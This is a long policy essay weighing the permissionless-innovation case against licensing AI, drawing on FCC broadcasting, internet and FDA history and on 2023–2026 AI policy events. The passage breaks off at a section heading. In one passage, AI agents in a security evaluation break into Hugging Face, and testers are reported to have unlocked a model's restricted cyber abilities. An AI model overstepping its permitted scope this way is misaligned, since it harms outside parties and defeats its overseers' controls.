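# Permissionless Innovation Scholars' Historical Argument Against Licensing AI

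## The argument and its origin in telephone, broadcasting and internet policy

Under permissionless innovation, anyone may by default launch a new product without prior approval, and the law deals with harms as they appear. Its defenders oppose licensing artificial intelligence (AI), which would require developers to get government approval before building, releasing or using a system. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called for an agency to issue such licences. The defenders respond mainly with history, arguing that American agencies with the power of prior approval slowed broadcasting, medicines, nuclear power and driverless cars, while the lightly regulated internet flourished.

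The opposite default is the precautionary principle, which keeps a new product off the market until its makers show that it is acceptably safe. Licensing is the usual way of writing that principle into law. Permissionless innovation relies instead on remedies that apply once a product is in use, such as liability suits, recalls, and consumer protection and fraud law. The Brookings commentary *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) takes a position between the two. It rejects AI licences as impractical and anti-competitive but calls for a dedicated regulator to set and enforce standards.

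### The scholars and the steps of their argument

Adam Thierer has done the most to develop the case. He was a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, from 2010 to 2022, according to the center's profile *Adam Thierer*. He then joined the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington. Earlier, he directed telecommunications studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, which partly explains why his leading example comes from telephones and broadcasting. He set out the position in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) and expanded it in the second edition (2016). With Andrea Castillo O'Sullivan and Raymond Russell, he then applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (2017). Jennifer Huddleston, a senior fellow in technology policy at the Cato Institute, makes a similar argument.

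Put together from these works, the argument runs as follows.

1. A rule of prior approval delays useful products and keeps some from ever appearing.
2. The people who lose by the delay seldom know it. Thierer borrows a contrast from the nineteenth-century economist Frédéric Bastiat, between the effects of a policy that everyone sees and the effects that nobody sees, and complains that policy analysts mostly count the visible ones.
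3. Established firms turn the approval process against newcomers. This is part of regulatory capture, an agency's drift towards serving the firms it regulates.
4. People find out what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes, and after-the-fact remedies can handle most of the harm done on the way.
5. American history bears this out: communications firms that needed licences stagnated, and computing and internet firms that needed none did not.
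6. AI belongs with computing and the internet, so the policy that worked for them should work for it.
7. Governments should therefore not license AI by default, and anyone who wants an exception carries the burden of proof.

Thierer's definition of the precautionary principle is stricter than the one above. He defines it as the belief that innovations should wait until their developers prove they will cause no harm at all. Hardly any licensing agency requires that; drug regulators approve medicines with known side effects every year. So a reader could agree with Thierer that demanding proof of harmlessness is foolish and still want a licence with a less demanding standard. This objection doesn't affect the first three steps of the argument, since any approval takes time and firms can lobby any agency that grants one.

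The comparison in step 6 has held up less well. In 2017 Thierer and colleagues expected most AI of the next few decades to remain "weak and highly specialized", useless outside the task it was built for. Within six years, chatbots built on a single model were writing code, essays and legal drafts. The mistake removes one reason to think AI is no more dangerous than a web browser, but it also supports the paper's advice that policymakers should distrust forecasts, including those a licensing agency would have to act on.

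The argument depends most on step 4. Thierer takes it from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that someone who must know in advance how every trial will turn out can try nothing, and will go on living with old hazards that a new product might have reduced. This is a good argument as long as someone survives the error and can learn from it. Thierer accepts that limit and makes an exception for errors that no one would survive.

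### The exception for catastrophic risk

The wording of the exception has changed in ways that affect whether AI falls under it. In 2014 Thierer wrote only that the law had overridden the usual presumption where a potential harm was extreme and directly threatened physical well-being, and he called such cases extremely rare. The 2016 edition added a section on the exception because readers had asked about it more than anything else. In it, Thierer allows "at least a light version" of precaution where a new technology threatens harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. His examples include uranium and bazookas. A table in the same section adds that the harm should be highly probable, and it lists improbable harms and harms with an unclear timeline among those that generally do not justify precaution.

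In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), a study for R Street, Thierer uses a shorter list that omits immediacy and high probability. He writes that everyone would agree that "killer robots", meaning autonomous weapons, pose "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic" risks, and that some precautionary regulation may be necessary to avoid them.

Someone who sees a five per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in the next thirty years fears a harm that is irreversible and catastrophic, but neither immediate nor highly probable. That harm fails the 2016 test, while under the 2023 wording the only open question is whether it is tangible. Most people who want AI licences on safety grounds hold roughly this view, and the dispute with them is about whether the test should require a harm to be immediate and highly probable.

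The demand for high probability is also hard to reconcile with Thierer's own method. He wants officials to decide such cases by benefit-cost analysis, which multiplies the size of a loss by its likelihood. Under that method, a one per cent chance of losing $10 trillion is equivalent to a certain loss of $100 billion, so officials could not dismiss the risk merely because it is improbable. His better defence is that the same analysis must count the dangers that precaution creates. In the 2023 study, Thierer argues that blocking AI would deprive society of tools against other risks. He also doubts that any global control could work, because data and computing power, unlike uranium, are easy to obtain and have countless harmless uses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that existential risks rule out trial and error. Thierer replies that even if Bostrom is right, it does not follow that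 precaution should be the general rule.

### Broadcasting under licence

Thierer's fullest account of step 5, the historical step, is *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), also written for R Street. It mainly criticises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates American telephones and broadcasting. For most of the twentieth century, broadcasting stations needed an FCC licence, which the agency granted to applicants it judged to serve "the public interest". According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Ronald Coase* (2023), these licences fixed the service, the technology and the business model. The FCC turned away many would-be competitors, and the firms it licensed made large profits in what amounted to a cartel.

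Thierer's example of a victim is DuMont, which tried to build a national television network in the 1950s. Thierer says the FCC restricted the supply of channels and steered licences away from national and regional networks in the name of local programming. DuMont failed, and viewers waited some thirty years for a fourth network, Fox. Under the FCC's 1952 channel plan, most cities had no more than three stations on the band that ordinary sets could receive, so a fourth network had few stations to carry its programmes. But DuMont also lacked the radio profits that covered NBC's and CBS's early losses in television, and it might have failed even under a more favourable plan.

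The story of the spectrum auctions is stronger because somebody proposed the alternative at the time. Leo Herzel, a law student, suggested in 1951 that the government sell the right to use frequencies, and the economist Ronald Coase developed the idea in 1959. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, report that regulators, broadcasters and academic experts held that Coase did not understand radio and that nobody could define property in the airwaves. According to an account published by Clemson University, the FCC's first question to him was whether this was "all a big joke". The agency went on choosing between applicants by comparative hearings, known as beauty contests. When a commissioner raised auctions again in 1977, two colleagues compared the idea's chances to those of the Easter Bunny in a horse race.

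The first auction, which opened on 25 July 1994, sold ten paging licences for $617 million. By the end of 2008 the FCC had held 73 auctions and collected $52.6 billion. More than thirty other countries have also run auctions, and there is now little dispute about who was right in 1959.

### What the delay cost

Thierer does not estimate the delay, and writes that nobody can know how much earlier national wireless markets would have developed. Hausman (1997) estimated in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* that regulatory delay to cellular telephones cost American consumers close to $100 billion, including more than $25 billion in a single year.

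Jerry Hausman, an economist at MIT, treats a product that does not yet exist as having a "virtual price" just high enough to bring demand down to zero, since consumers cannot buy it at any price. The gain from launching it is the area under the demand curve between that price and the actual one. If the demand curve is a straight line, the gain is half the quantity sold times the difference between the two prices. The shape of the curve has to be estimated from sales after the launch.

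Hausman's worked example is the voice mail that local telephone companies began to sell around 1990. Using data on eighteen states between 1991 and 1994, he found that a one per cent rise in price cut subscriptions by about 1.6 per cent. In the simplest form of his formula, consumers' yearly gain equals their spending on the service divided by 0.6, which is this elasticity minus one. His full calculation, which also allows for income, gives a gain of $1.27 billion for 1994, with a standard error about half that size. If the elasticity were 1.3 instead of 1.6, the simple formula would give twice the gain.

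The cellular estimate also depends on when a usable and affordable service would have started if the FCC had not stood in the way, a date nobody can observe. The figure is best read as a sign that the loss ran to tens of billions of dollars, a large loss for a delay that protected very few people.

Other estimates measure different things. Hazlett and colleagues credit auctions with averting about $17 billion of losses, using a rule of thumb that puts the savings at about a third of auction revenue. That figure measures the benefit of selling licences instead of awarding them, and does not cover the years before 1994. The Mercatus Center publicised an estimate, which its economist Jerry Ellig had assembled from the scholarly literature, that spectrum management cost consumers at least $77 billion, out of a yearly bill of up to $105 billion for all federal telecommunications regulation. In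 a 2005 article for the Cato Institute, Ellig gave the annual total as $75 billion in transfers of wealth, $25 billion in lost consumer welfare and $41 billion in lost social welfare. The largest item was therefore money that regulation moved from one group to another, and the totals cover subsidies and other rules as well as licences.

### Rationing and safety review

How much of this applies to AI depends on the purpose of the broadcasting licence. Two stations on the same frequency in the same town interfere with each other, so someone has to decide who may transmit, and the FCC used licences to allocate a limited number of places. The AI licences now under discussion would require a system to be safe enough to release, but need not limit the number of licensees. A new AI company could therefore enter the market by meeting the standard, whereas DuMont could not have won a place by being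 a better broadcaster. Broadcasters also still needed permission under auctions, because the winner of an auction receives an FCC licence, and Hazlett and colleagues complain that the agency still decides how much spectrum to release and for what uses.

The scholars can reasonably reply that interference harms third parties, and that the FCC's stated reason for dictating technologies and business models in advance was to prevent it. In that respect the broadcasting licence did resemble a safety rule. Coase objected that the FCC tried to minimise interference when it should have tried to get the most value from the airwaves, even if that meant allowing some interference. An AI regulator would be similarly tempted to minimise accidents if the public blamed it for them but never for products that failed to appear. Hausman points out that competitors of a new telephone service have a strong incentive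 to use the approval proceedings to stop or delay it. A vague safety standard would give an AI developer's rivals as much to argue about as a vague public interest standard gave those competitors.

The reply supports a warning against letting an agency judge applicants by loose criteria and hear objections from their rivals. It has less force against a published technical test that any developer can pass, and the FCC ran something like that for telephone equipment.

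### Computing, "born free"

Thierer contrasts the computer industry, which he calls "born free" of any regulator of its own, with cable, satellite and wireless firms, which were born into captivity because FCC rules applied to them from the start. Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no operating permit to launch a new line of computers or software. Thierer asks readers to imagine that the FCC had authority over computing in the 1950s and ruled that only mainframes with vacuum tubes served the public interest. In his view, transistor computers and then personal computers would probably have arrived much later.

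Computers became a network by way of the telephone system, which FCC rules did much to open to other companies. AT&T, the telephone monopoly, had long forbidden customers to attach other companies' equipment to its lines. The FCC struck down that ban in its 1968 Carterfone decision, which concerned a device for linking two-way radios to the telephone. In the following decade it set up a registration scheme that let customers plug in any device that met technical standards for protecting the network. Answering machines and modems reached American homes this way. In the Computer Inquiries, three proceedings that ran from 1966 into the 1980s, the FCC kept data processing free of telephone regulation and required AT&T to sell transmission to independent data companies on equal terms. Dial-up internet providers later built their businesses on those lines.

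A defender of permissionless innovation can answer that Carterfone only removed an obstacle that regulators had allowed to stand for decades. Thierer describes regulation of this period as a cycle in which officials kept adding rules to repair the damage of earlier ones, and he blames policy for the monopoly in the first place. The Computer Inquiries also had a price, and Hausman's voice mail example is part of it. AT&T proposed the service in the late 1970s. The FCC, anxious to keep data services apart from the telephone monopoly, refused to let the Bell companies offer it together with their ordinary service and did not relent until 1986. (The next two years of delay came from the antitrust decree that had broken up AT&T, so the regulator cannot take the blame for the whole decade.)

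Both points are fair, and they make the contrast less clear than Thierer presents it. Modem makers were free to innovate because a regulator forced a monopolist to let their devices connect to its network, and they still had to register their products. The narrower claim that no agency decided case by case which online services should be allowed to exist still holds.

Public funding also complicates the story. The Defense Department paid for ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, and government agencies and universities ran it. Thierer quotes a 1982 handbook in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that commercial use of ARPANET was illegal. He argues that the ban held back enormous benefits, which appeared as soon as it ended. He treats the public period as another case of restriction, and the flood of websites, search engines and online shops after the network opened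 to commerce supports him. But that growth does not show that private firms would have built an open network by themselves. The handbook's warning was about email, so at least one major online product already worked while the network was subsidised and closed to commerce. Public funding and then commercial freedom both appear to have contributed to the internet's success, but the scholars draw their lesson only from the commercial period.

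### Section 230 and the 1997 Framework

Thierer credits three decisions of the 1990s with setting the default policy for the internet. The government opened the network to commerce. Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which mostly left the internet alone but included Section 230. That section shields online services from liability for what their users post. In July 1997 the Clinton administration declared in its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce that "the private sector should lead" and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade. According to official figures that Thierer cites, the digital economy made up 10.3 per cent of American output and employed 8 million people in 2021.

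Those figures don't isolate the effect of policy. The price of computing power collapsed in the same decades, whereas television in the 1950s did not benefit from a comparable technological advance. Thierer himself lists processing power, storage and miniaturisation among the drivers of the digital revolution.

Section 230 is more awkward for step 4 of the argument, which holds that the public should accept products without prior approval because the courts will deal with harms afterwards. Thierer calls Section 230 the linchpin of the growth of online platforms, but it took a large class of harms away from the courts. On his own account, the internet flourished with neither prior approval nor full liability, so it is a poor test of whether after-the-fact remedies can replace a licence. The scholars can correctly reply that the immunity covers only what other people post, that companies still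 answered for their own conduct, and that the Federal Trade Commission continued to pursue unfair and deceptive practices. But by that reasoning, an AI developer, whose system writes its own output, would face the heavier liability that Section 230 spared the platforms, and the platforms' history does not show how innovation fares under that liability.

A comparison with Europe should be cleaner, since both places had the same technology. Thierer finds it hard to name a leading information technology company based in Europe, and blames heavy regulation and paperwork. Huddleston, in an interview with the trade publication PYMNTS, contrasted America's "permissionless approach" with a European one in which innovators need a permission of sorts before they start. That may prove a fair description of Europe's approach to AI, but it is wrong for the internet, because the European Union's e-commerce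 directive of 2000 forbids member states to require prior authorisation for online services. The scholars may be right that compliance duties drove European founders to America, but those duties did not amount to a licensing requirement.

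## The case against licensing AI, 2023 to 2026

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency would enforce safety standards and could revoke licences. Microsoft soon proposed a similar scheme that also covered the data centres that house large models.

### What would have needed a licence

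In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law. According to *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), an assessment by a mostly Stanford team, companies would have needed a licence from an independent oversight body to deploy "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" or AI for high-risk situations. Applicants would have had to register their models, test them before deployment, manage their risks, report incidents and submit to audits.

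Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed licensing companies by size, with thresholds for monthly users and yearly sales. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT, so a size test would not have covered the release that started the debate.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including OpenAI researchers, made the fullest case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and that a model's abilities spread quickly to other people. If the risks to public safety were severe enough, a developer would need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely. It might even need one to build the model, because someone could steal it, it could leak during a small trial, or the developer could use it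 privately without ever releasing it. This argument directly challenges after-the-fact remedies such as product recalls, because nobody can recall a model that strangers have copied.

### Expertise and capture

Thierer and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, replied to the Senate hearing within three weeks with *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and many medical devices before sale.

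Thierer and Chilson begin by pointing out that Congress has never put one agency in charge of a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses, such as computing. Courts, consumer protection agencies and specialised regulators have divided the work. Thierer and Chilson think this is sensible, because the usual reason for creating an agency is to provide expertise nobody else has. Although AI has a common core of technical knowledge, judging whether it is safe in a car mostly takes knowledge of cars, which the agencies that regulate cars already have. An agency with power over every use of AI would regulate the whole economy and become, in their words, a "shadow legislator".

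This is a good argument against a regulator for all AI. It works less well against a licence for a few frontier models, because some of their dangers are not tied to any particular use. A model that can break into widely used software threatens hospitals, banks and power companies, so somebody has to test the model itself. The federal government has had to build that skill almost from nothing. Its testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had carried out forty evaluations by May 2026 with a staff of about thirty, according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026). Those numbers also support Thierer's worry about delay, since a compulsory review by thirty people would soon develop a backlog.

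Thierer and Chilson add a mechanism to the general argument about capture. They argue that an agency regulating a single industry shares the leading firms' interest in avoiding disruption, and that firms that help write the first rules can then use them to raise their rivals' costs. They found the hearing memorable for how chummy Altman was with the senators.

Critics with no attachment to permissionless innovation agree with much of this. Guha and colleagues expect licensing to favour established companies, which can bear the costs more easily, and warn that onerous requirements could amount to a partial ban. Tom Wheeler, who wrote the Brookings commentary against AI licences, was responsible for more than three million spectrum licences as FCC chairman from 2013 to 2017. He recalls that broadcasting licences were originally meant to promote competition and a diversity of voices, and that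 the industry gradually got those expectations weakened or removed. A threshold like Altman's would spare small firms at first, but they would have to apply for a licence just as their models became good enough to compete with those of licensed companies.

Wheeler would keep the standards and the agency that Altman proposed, but drop the licence and apply the standards to every provider of AI. His model is the FCC's rule for devices that emit radio signals. The talking toy Tickle Me Elmo had to meet limits on interference because it emitted a weak signal, but the FCC left its design to the manufacturer. The example is closer to prior approval than Wheeler suggests, because a manufacturer must show that such a device complies before selling it. But any toy that complies may be sold, as was the case with the telephone equipment that the FCC registered.

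### Reviewing a model that keeps changing

Thierer and Chilson argue that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so a compulsory audit or impact assessment could be obsolete before it was finished. This objection applies even more strongly to licences. Thierer and Chilson also argue that every required sign-off gives opponents another chance to block a product, and that audits and assessments are subjective because no scientific method can settle how to rank privacy, safety and accuracy when they conflict.

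Guha and colleagues argue that a licensing agency would have to decide which model updates require a new application, since an update can change how a model behaves or how easily an attacker can misuse it. The agency would also have to decide which uses a general model must be safe for. Crash tests are useful because they imitate real accidents, but developers train a general model for no particular task and may not know most of its uses when they finish it.

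These difficulties are serious, but the FDA has dealt with a version of them. It had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, including 221 in 2023, and it has begun to explore approvals that cover a plan of limited later updates. These devices, though, are narrow products with known uses. A regulator could avoid the question of how a frontier model will be used by testing it for a single dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, instead of for safety in general. The federal government took this approach in 2026.

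### Surveillance and free speech

A licensing agency also has to find the people who never apply. In TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Thierer warns that stopping unlicensed developers from training frontier systems would take "Orwellian" levels of surveillance. In his 2023 study of existential risk, he reasons that officials can track drones and other weapons because they are physical objects, whereas code is intangible and people can do AI research at home on ordinary hardware. He concludes that even a ban on killer robots would do little to slow an AI arms race. Wheeler, drawing on experience, compares the problem to pirate radio. The FCC searches for pirate stations with direction-finding vehicles, and one station it shut down consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expects free, open models to make "pirate AI" possible in the same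 way.

The objection is weaker for the largest models. Training one takes enormous computing power, and a government can inspect big data centres without monitoring personal computers. This advantage may not last, because, as Guha and colleagues note, smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. A regulator with a fixed computing threshold would therefore miss a growing number of capable systems, and one that kept lowering the threshold would end up monitoring ordinary businesses and eventually ordinary people. Thierer's fear is more plausible in a licensing system's later years than in its first.

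David Inserra of the Cato Institute objects to licensing on free speech grounds. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (2024), he observes that users who dislike a chatbot's politics can switch to another in a few clicks, since a chatbot, unlike a social network, does not become more useful when their friends use it. This ability to switch protects free expression only as long as new companies can enter the market, and he expects rules such as the Blumenthal-Hawley licence to keep them out. He also expects governments to use AI rules against misinformation and hate speech, categories that include much lawful opinion.

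Inserra accepts that companies should stop their models from producing malware or instructions for bioweapons. On paper, a licence limited to such abilities would not cover political opinion. The remaining worry is that officials could use it to hold back a model for political reasons and claim it was for security.

### The alternatives

Thierer and Chilson want officials to examine AI one application at a time, ask how far customers, reputation and industry codes already control the risks, and fill any serious gap by strengthening an existing agency. Several existing agencies can already recall defective products. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2024) added that Congress should override the patchwork of state and local AI laws, and that regulation should concern what AI systems do, not how developers build them. Inserra also favours enforcing existing law, along with "soft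 law" (voluntary standards and codes of practice).

This programme opposes a new licence for AI in general, but it would leave prior approval in place for AI in medicine, because the FDA is one of the existing agencies.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept more of Thierer's history than most of his critics do. They think the hands-off policy suited the early internet, and they reject FDA-style licensing of AI for now. But they argue that support for his position usually depends on an unstated belief that AI will not become far more powerful. A person can oppose overregulating nuclear power stations and still want a law against private citizens buying nuclear weapons. If AI acquires military uses on anything like that scale, some regulation will follow, whatever one thinks of markets.

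Winter and Bullock also argue that governments should prepare to regulate before the danger appears. A government needs years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and give officials suitable legal powers, and one that starts late is likely to regulate harshly and incompetently. They therefore favor spending almost without limit on preparation and leaving developers largely alone in the meantime. Thierer could answer that an agency with a large staff and broad powers will find reasons to use them, and Winter and Bullock themselves observe that regulatory regimes are hard to reverse. Their essay appeared on 20 April 2026, and an example of hasty regulation soon followed.

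### From voluntary tests to export controls

In 2024 Guha and colleagues could still question how much danger the leading models added, since Wikipedia gave much the same pointers on creating a pandemic as a chatbot did. That doubt became hard to sustain for computer security in April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos could quickly find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades in widely used software. Anthropic gave only a handful of partner companies access to the model.

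On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the government was studying an executive order that would allow such models to be released to the public only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). A Republican White House was now considering the kind of FDA for algorithms that Thierer had argued against for three years.

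The order that President Trump signed was much milder. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the White House had cancelled a signing in May over worries about innovation and competition from China, and then cut the government's review period from up to 90 days to 30. Under the final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated 2 June, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The text rules out using the scheme to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials had 60 days to work out the details.

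Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

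The government and Anthropic give different reasons for the export controls. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Both models became available again the next day.

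An export control is a licence requirement, because the company needs the government's permission to supply foreigners. So for eighteen days the United States required licences for two frontier models, under powers that nobody had expected it to use on them.

### "A licensing system in disguise"

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute thinks the controls on Fable were worse than a formal licence. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), he argues that a licensing law would require officials to decide on technical grounds, publish their reasons and hear appeals, and would specify what they may do to a company. In June, nobody outside the government knew what had made Fable too dangerous to sell or what would make it safe enough. The government relied on verbal evidence, the public learned of the workaround from the press, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls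 lifted.

Londoño blames the June order for more than it did. Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary scheme, and the controls came ten days into that period, under separate powers. He also infers that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation. Yet by his own account, Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that it was safe. If so, cooperating did not protect the company, which is a worse problem than retaliation against companies that refuse.

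Londoño asks Congress for a statutory regime with clear criteria that cover only significant risks and with checks on the regulators. He still considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, and he does not say that developers should need permission. But he concedes a good deal by asking for a statute. In 2023 Thierer and Chilson had offered existing agencies and existing law as the alternative to a licence, and an existing agency applying existing law then forced Fable off the market. The lack of a licensing statute evidently does not guarantee permissionless innovation. Londoño also grants that the government can have legitimate security concerns about a model, and that a written procedure would restrain officials better than none. His remaining disagreement with supporters of a narrow licence is about what the procedure should contain.

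The scholars can fairly count the episode as support for their warnings about arbitrary power. A statute would not abolish that power, and Congress could write a bad one. Thierer and his R Street colleague Nicholas Thielman think that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar did so in September, when they introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) describes a bill that would pause AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Thierer and Thielman see a contradiction with Sanders's earlier plans to fund public programmes from AI companies' returns. They are right that a pause would shrink those returns, but this does not weaken the safety case for one, because anyone who believed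 that superintelligence might kill people would be unlikely to accept that risk for the revenue. An indefinite pause also differs from a licence, which a developer can obtain by meeting a standard.

The administration kept to voluntary arrangements. It completed its testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September, so Londoño's complaint about secret standards still applied. At the end of September, the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an industry accord. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

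### The Hugging Face break-in

The Blumenthal-Hawley licence and the June order both focus on the period just before a model is released to users. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

A licence that applies only at release would not have prevented the break-in, because the damage happened during testing. It might make such accidents more common, since an agency that wants proof of safety will ask for more tests of dangerous abilities. The break-in is better evidence for the development licence that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, under which a company would have to show adequate security and assess the risks before training a model. But that licence would also have to cover how a company runs its own evaluations. Inspectors would then be supervising research as it happened, and the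 scholars' objections about expertise and speed are strongest against that kind of supervision.

Under permissionless innovation, if a test of an AI model caused an accident, the developer would learn from it and a court would decide afterward who should pay. This works only if the developer can pay for the damage, and a test of a more capable model could do harm well beyond that.

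## Drug approval: what delay cost and what review prevented

Kevin Hassett spoke of approving AI models "just like an FDA drug", naming the agency that opponents of licensing criticise most. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) appeared in response. Its authors refer to Thierer and Chilson's 2023 paper as their own, so the same pair wrote both. The 2026 article relies much more than the earlier paper on medical history, which economists and doctors have studied for fifty years.

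### How a medicine gets approved

A company first tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals. It then needs the FDA's permission to test it on people. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, an attack on the agency, describes the usual three phases. Phase 1 looks for toxicity and side effects, mostly in fewer than a hundred healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in several hundred people, some of whom get a comparison treatment. Phase 3 takes years, involves hundreds to thousands of patients and examines details such as the best dose. The company then submits its results, sometimes more than 100,000 pages, and the FDA decides whether the benefits for a stated use outweigh the risks. After approval, the agency collects reports of harm and can demand new warnings or further studies.

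Thierer and Chilson write that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from discovery to approval, while an AI model stays current for 10 to 15 months. Research and trials take up most of the drug's years, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute concedes that much of the testing would happen without the FDA. The agency's review of the finished application took 1.4 years on average in 1996–98, according to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, by the economists Daniel Klein and Alexander Tabarrok.

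Congress gave the FDA its powers over new drugs in stages. Under a 1906 law, officials could act only against products already on sale. In 1937 a badly prepared antibiotic, Elixir Sulfanilamide, poisoned more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. An application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected. Amendments in 1962 also required proof that the drug works and ended automatic approval.

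### Four charges against the FDA

Thierer and Chilson accuse the FDA of delaying beta blockers, AIDS treatments, early COVID tests and consumer genetic tests.

In October 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists demonstrated outside FDA headquarters to demand experimental drugs. Their complaint was just, because officials were protecting dying people from risks those people wanted to take. But the FDA had already approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, after a review of only 107 days, and it later widened access to unapproved treatments. The main problem for patients was that no drug yet worked well, and effective combinations did not arrive until the mid-1990s.

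The charge against the FDA over COVID testing is stronger. In February 2020 its rules kept hospital and university laboratories from using their own coronavirus tests without authorisation, at a time when the government's test was faulty. The agency relaxed the rules at the end of the month. In March it let companies sell antibody tests without review, but many were so inaccurate that it reversed the policy in May.

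In 2013 the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop selling its genetic health reports, and in 2015 it began to allow some again. The agency feared that a wrong result about breast cancer risk could lead a woman to have needless surgery or skip screening. Thierer and Chilson suggest that the reports might have prompted earlier screening. Either may be true for some customers, but neither side has counted how many.

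### Where the beta-blocker figure comes from

Beta blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Thierer and Chilson write that experts estimate that delaying them caused thousands of deaths a year. They don't name the experts, but their dates match those of Klein and Tabarrok, who cite William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester. Wardell published his estimate in 1978 and repeated it in *Rx* (1979), where he wrote that if one beta blocker, practolol, "were available and used optimally in heart attack patients here", it would save at least 10,000 lives a year.

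Wardell did not show the calculation in that article. The evidence at the time included a trial of 3,038 patients who started treatment one to four weeks after a heart attack, in which significantly fewer of those on practolol died. Wardell presumably applied a result like this to the whole country. Figures from the Competitive Enterprise Institute allow a rough check. It counted 700,000 heart attack patients a year in American hospitals in the 1980s, of whom 9 per cent died there, leaving about 637,000 survivors. If they all took the drug, it would have to prevent about 16 deaths per thousand to save 10,000 lives, which is a modest effect.

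Not all heart attack patients would have taken a beta-blocker had the FDA approved one sooner. Nineteen years after the agency approved one for use after heart attacks, UCSF's *Wider use of beta-blockers after heart attacks could save thousands of lives* (2000) reported that doctors still prescribed these drugs to too few patients.

Practolol is also an awkward example for the case. The trial's organisers stopped it early because practolol was seriously damaging patients' eyes, skin and abdominal lining, and its maker had already withdrawn it from general use in Britain. Wardell knew this and thought the risk acceptable for people in danger of a second heart attack. Safer beta blockers turned out to give the same protection. The large Norwegian trial that established this for timolol was not published until 1981, and the FDA approved timolol for heart attack survivors that year. Another beta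 blocker, propranolol, had been on the American market since the late 1960s, and doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for unapproved uses.

The agency still bears some blame. Its commissioner, Donald Kennedy, defended the delay by saying that some beta blockers might cause tumours, and Wardell replied that the resulting tests had tied up American heart research for about seven years. The evidence seems to support a total of thousands of deaths. Larger totals need more generous assumptions. The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Congress* reported an estimate by Louis Lasagna, another drug researcher, that a seven-year delay caused 119,000 deaths. A column in The Patriot Post (2018) says that the FDA predicted in 1981 that the first such drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year. Seven times 17,000 is 119,000, so Lasagna seems to have applied the agency's most hopeful figure to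 every year of the delay.

Doctors can also adopt beta blockers too eagerly. The New England Journal of Medicine's blog reported a rough estimate that as many as 10,000 people might have died because doctors followed guidelines recommending the drugs around surgery.

### Why a regulator may prefer delay

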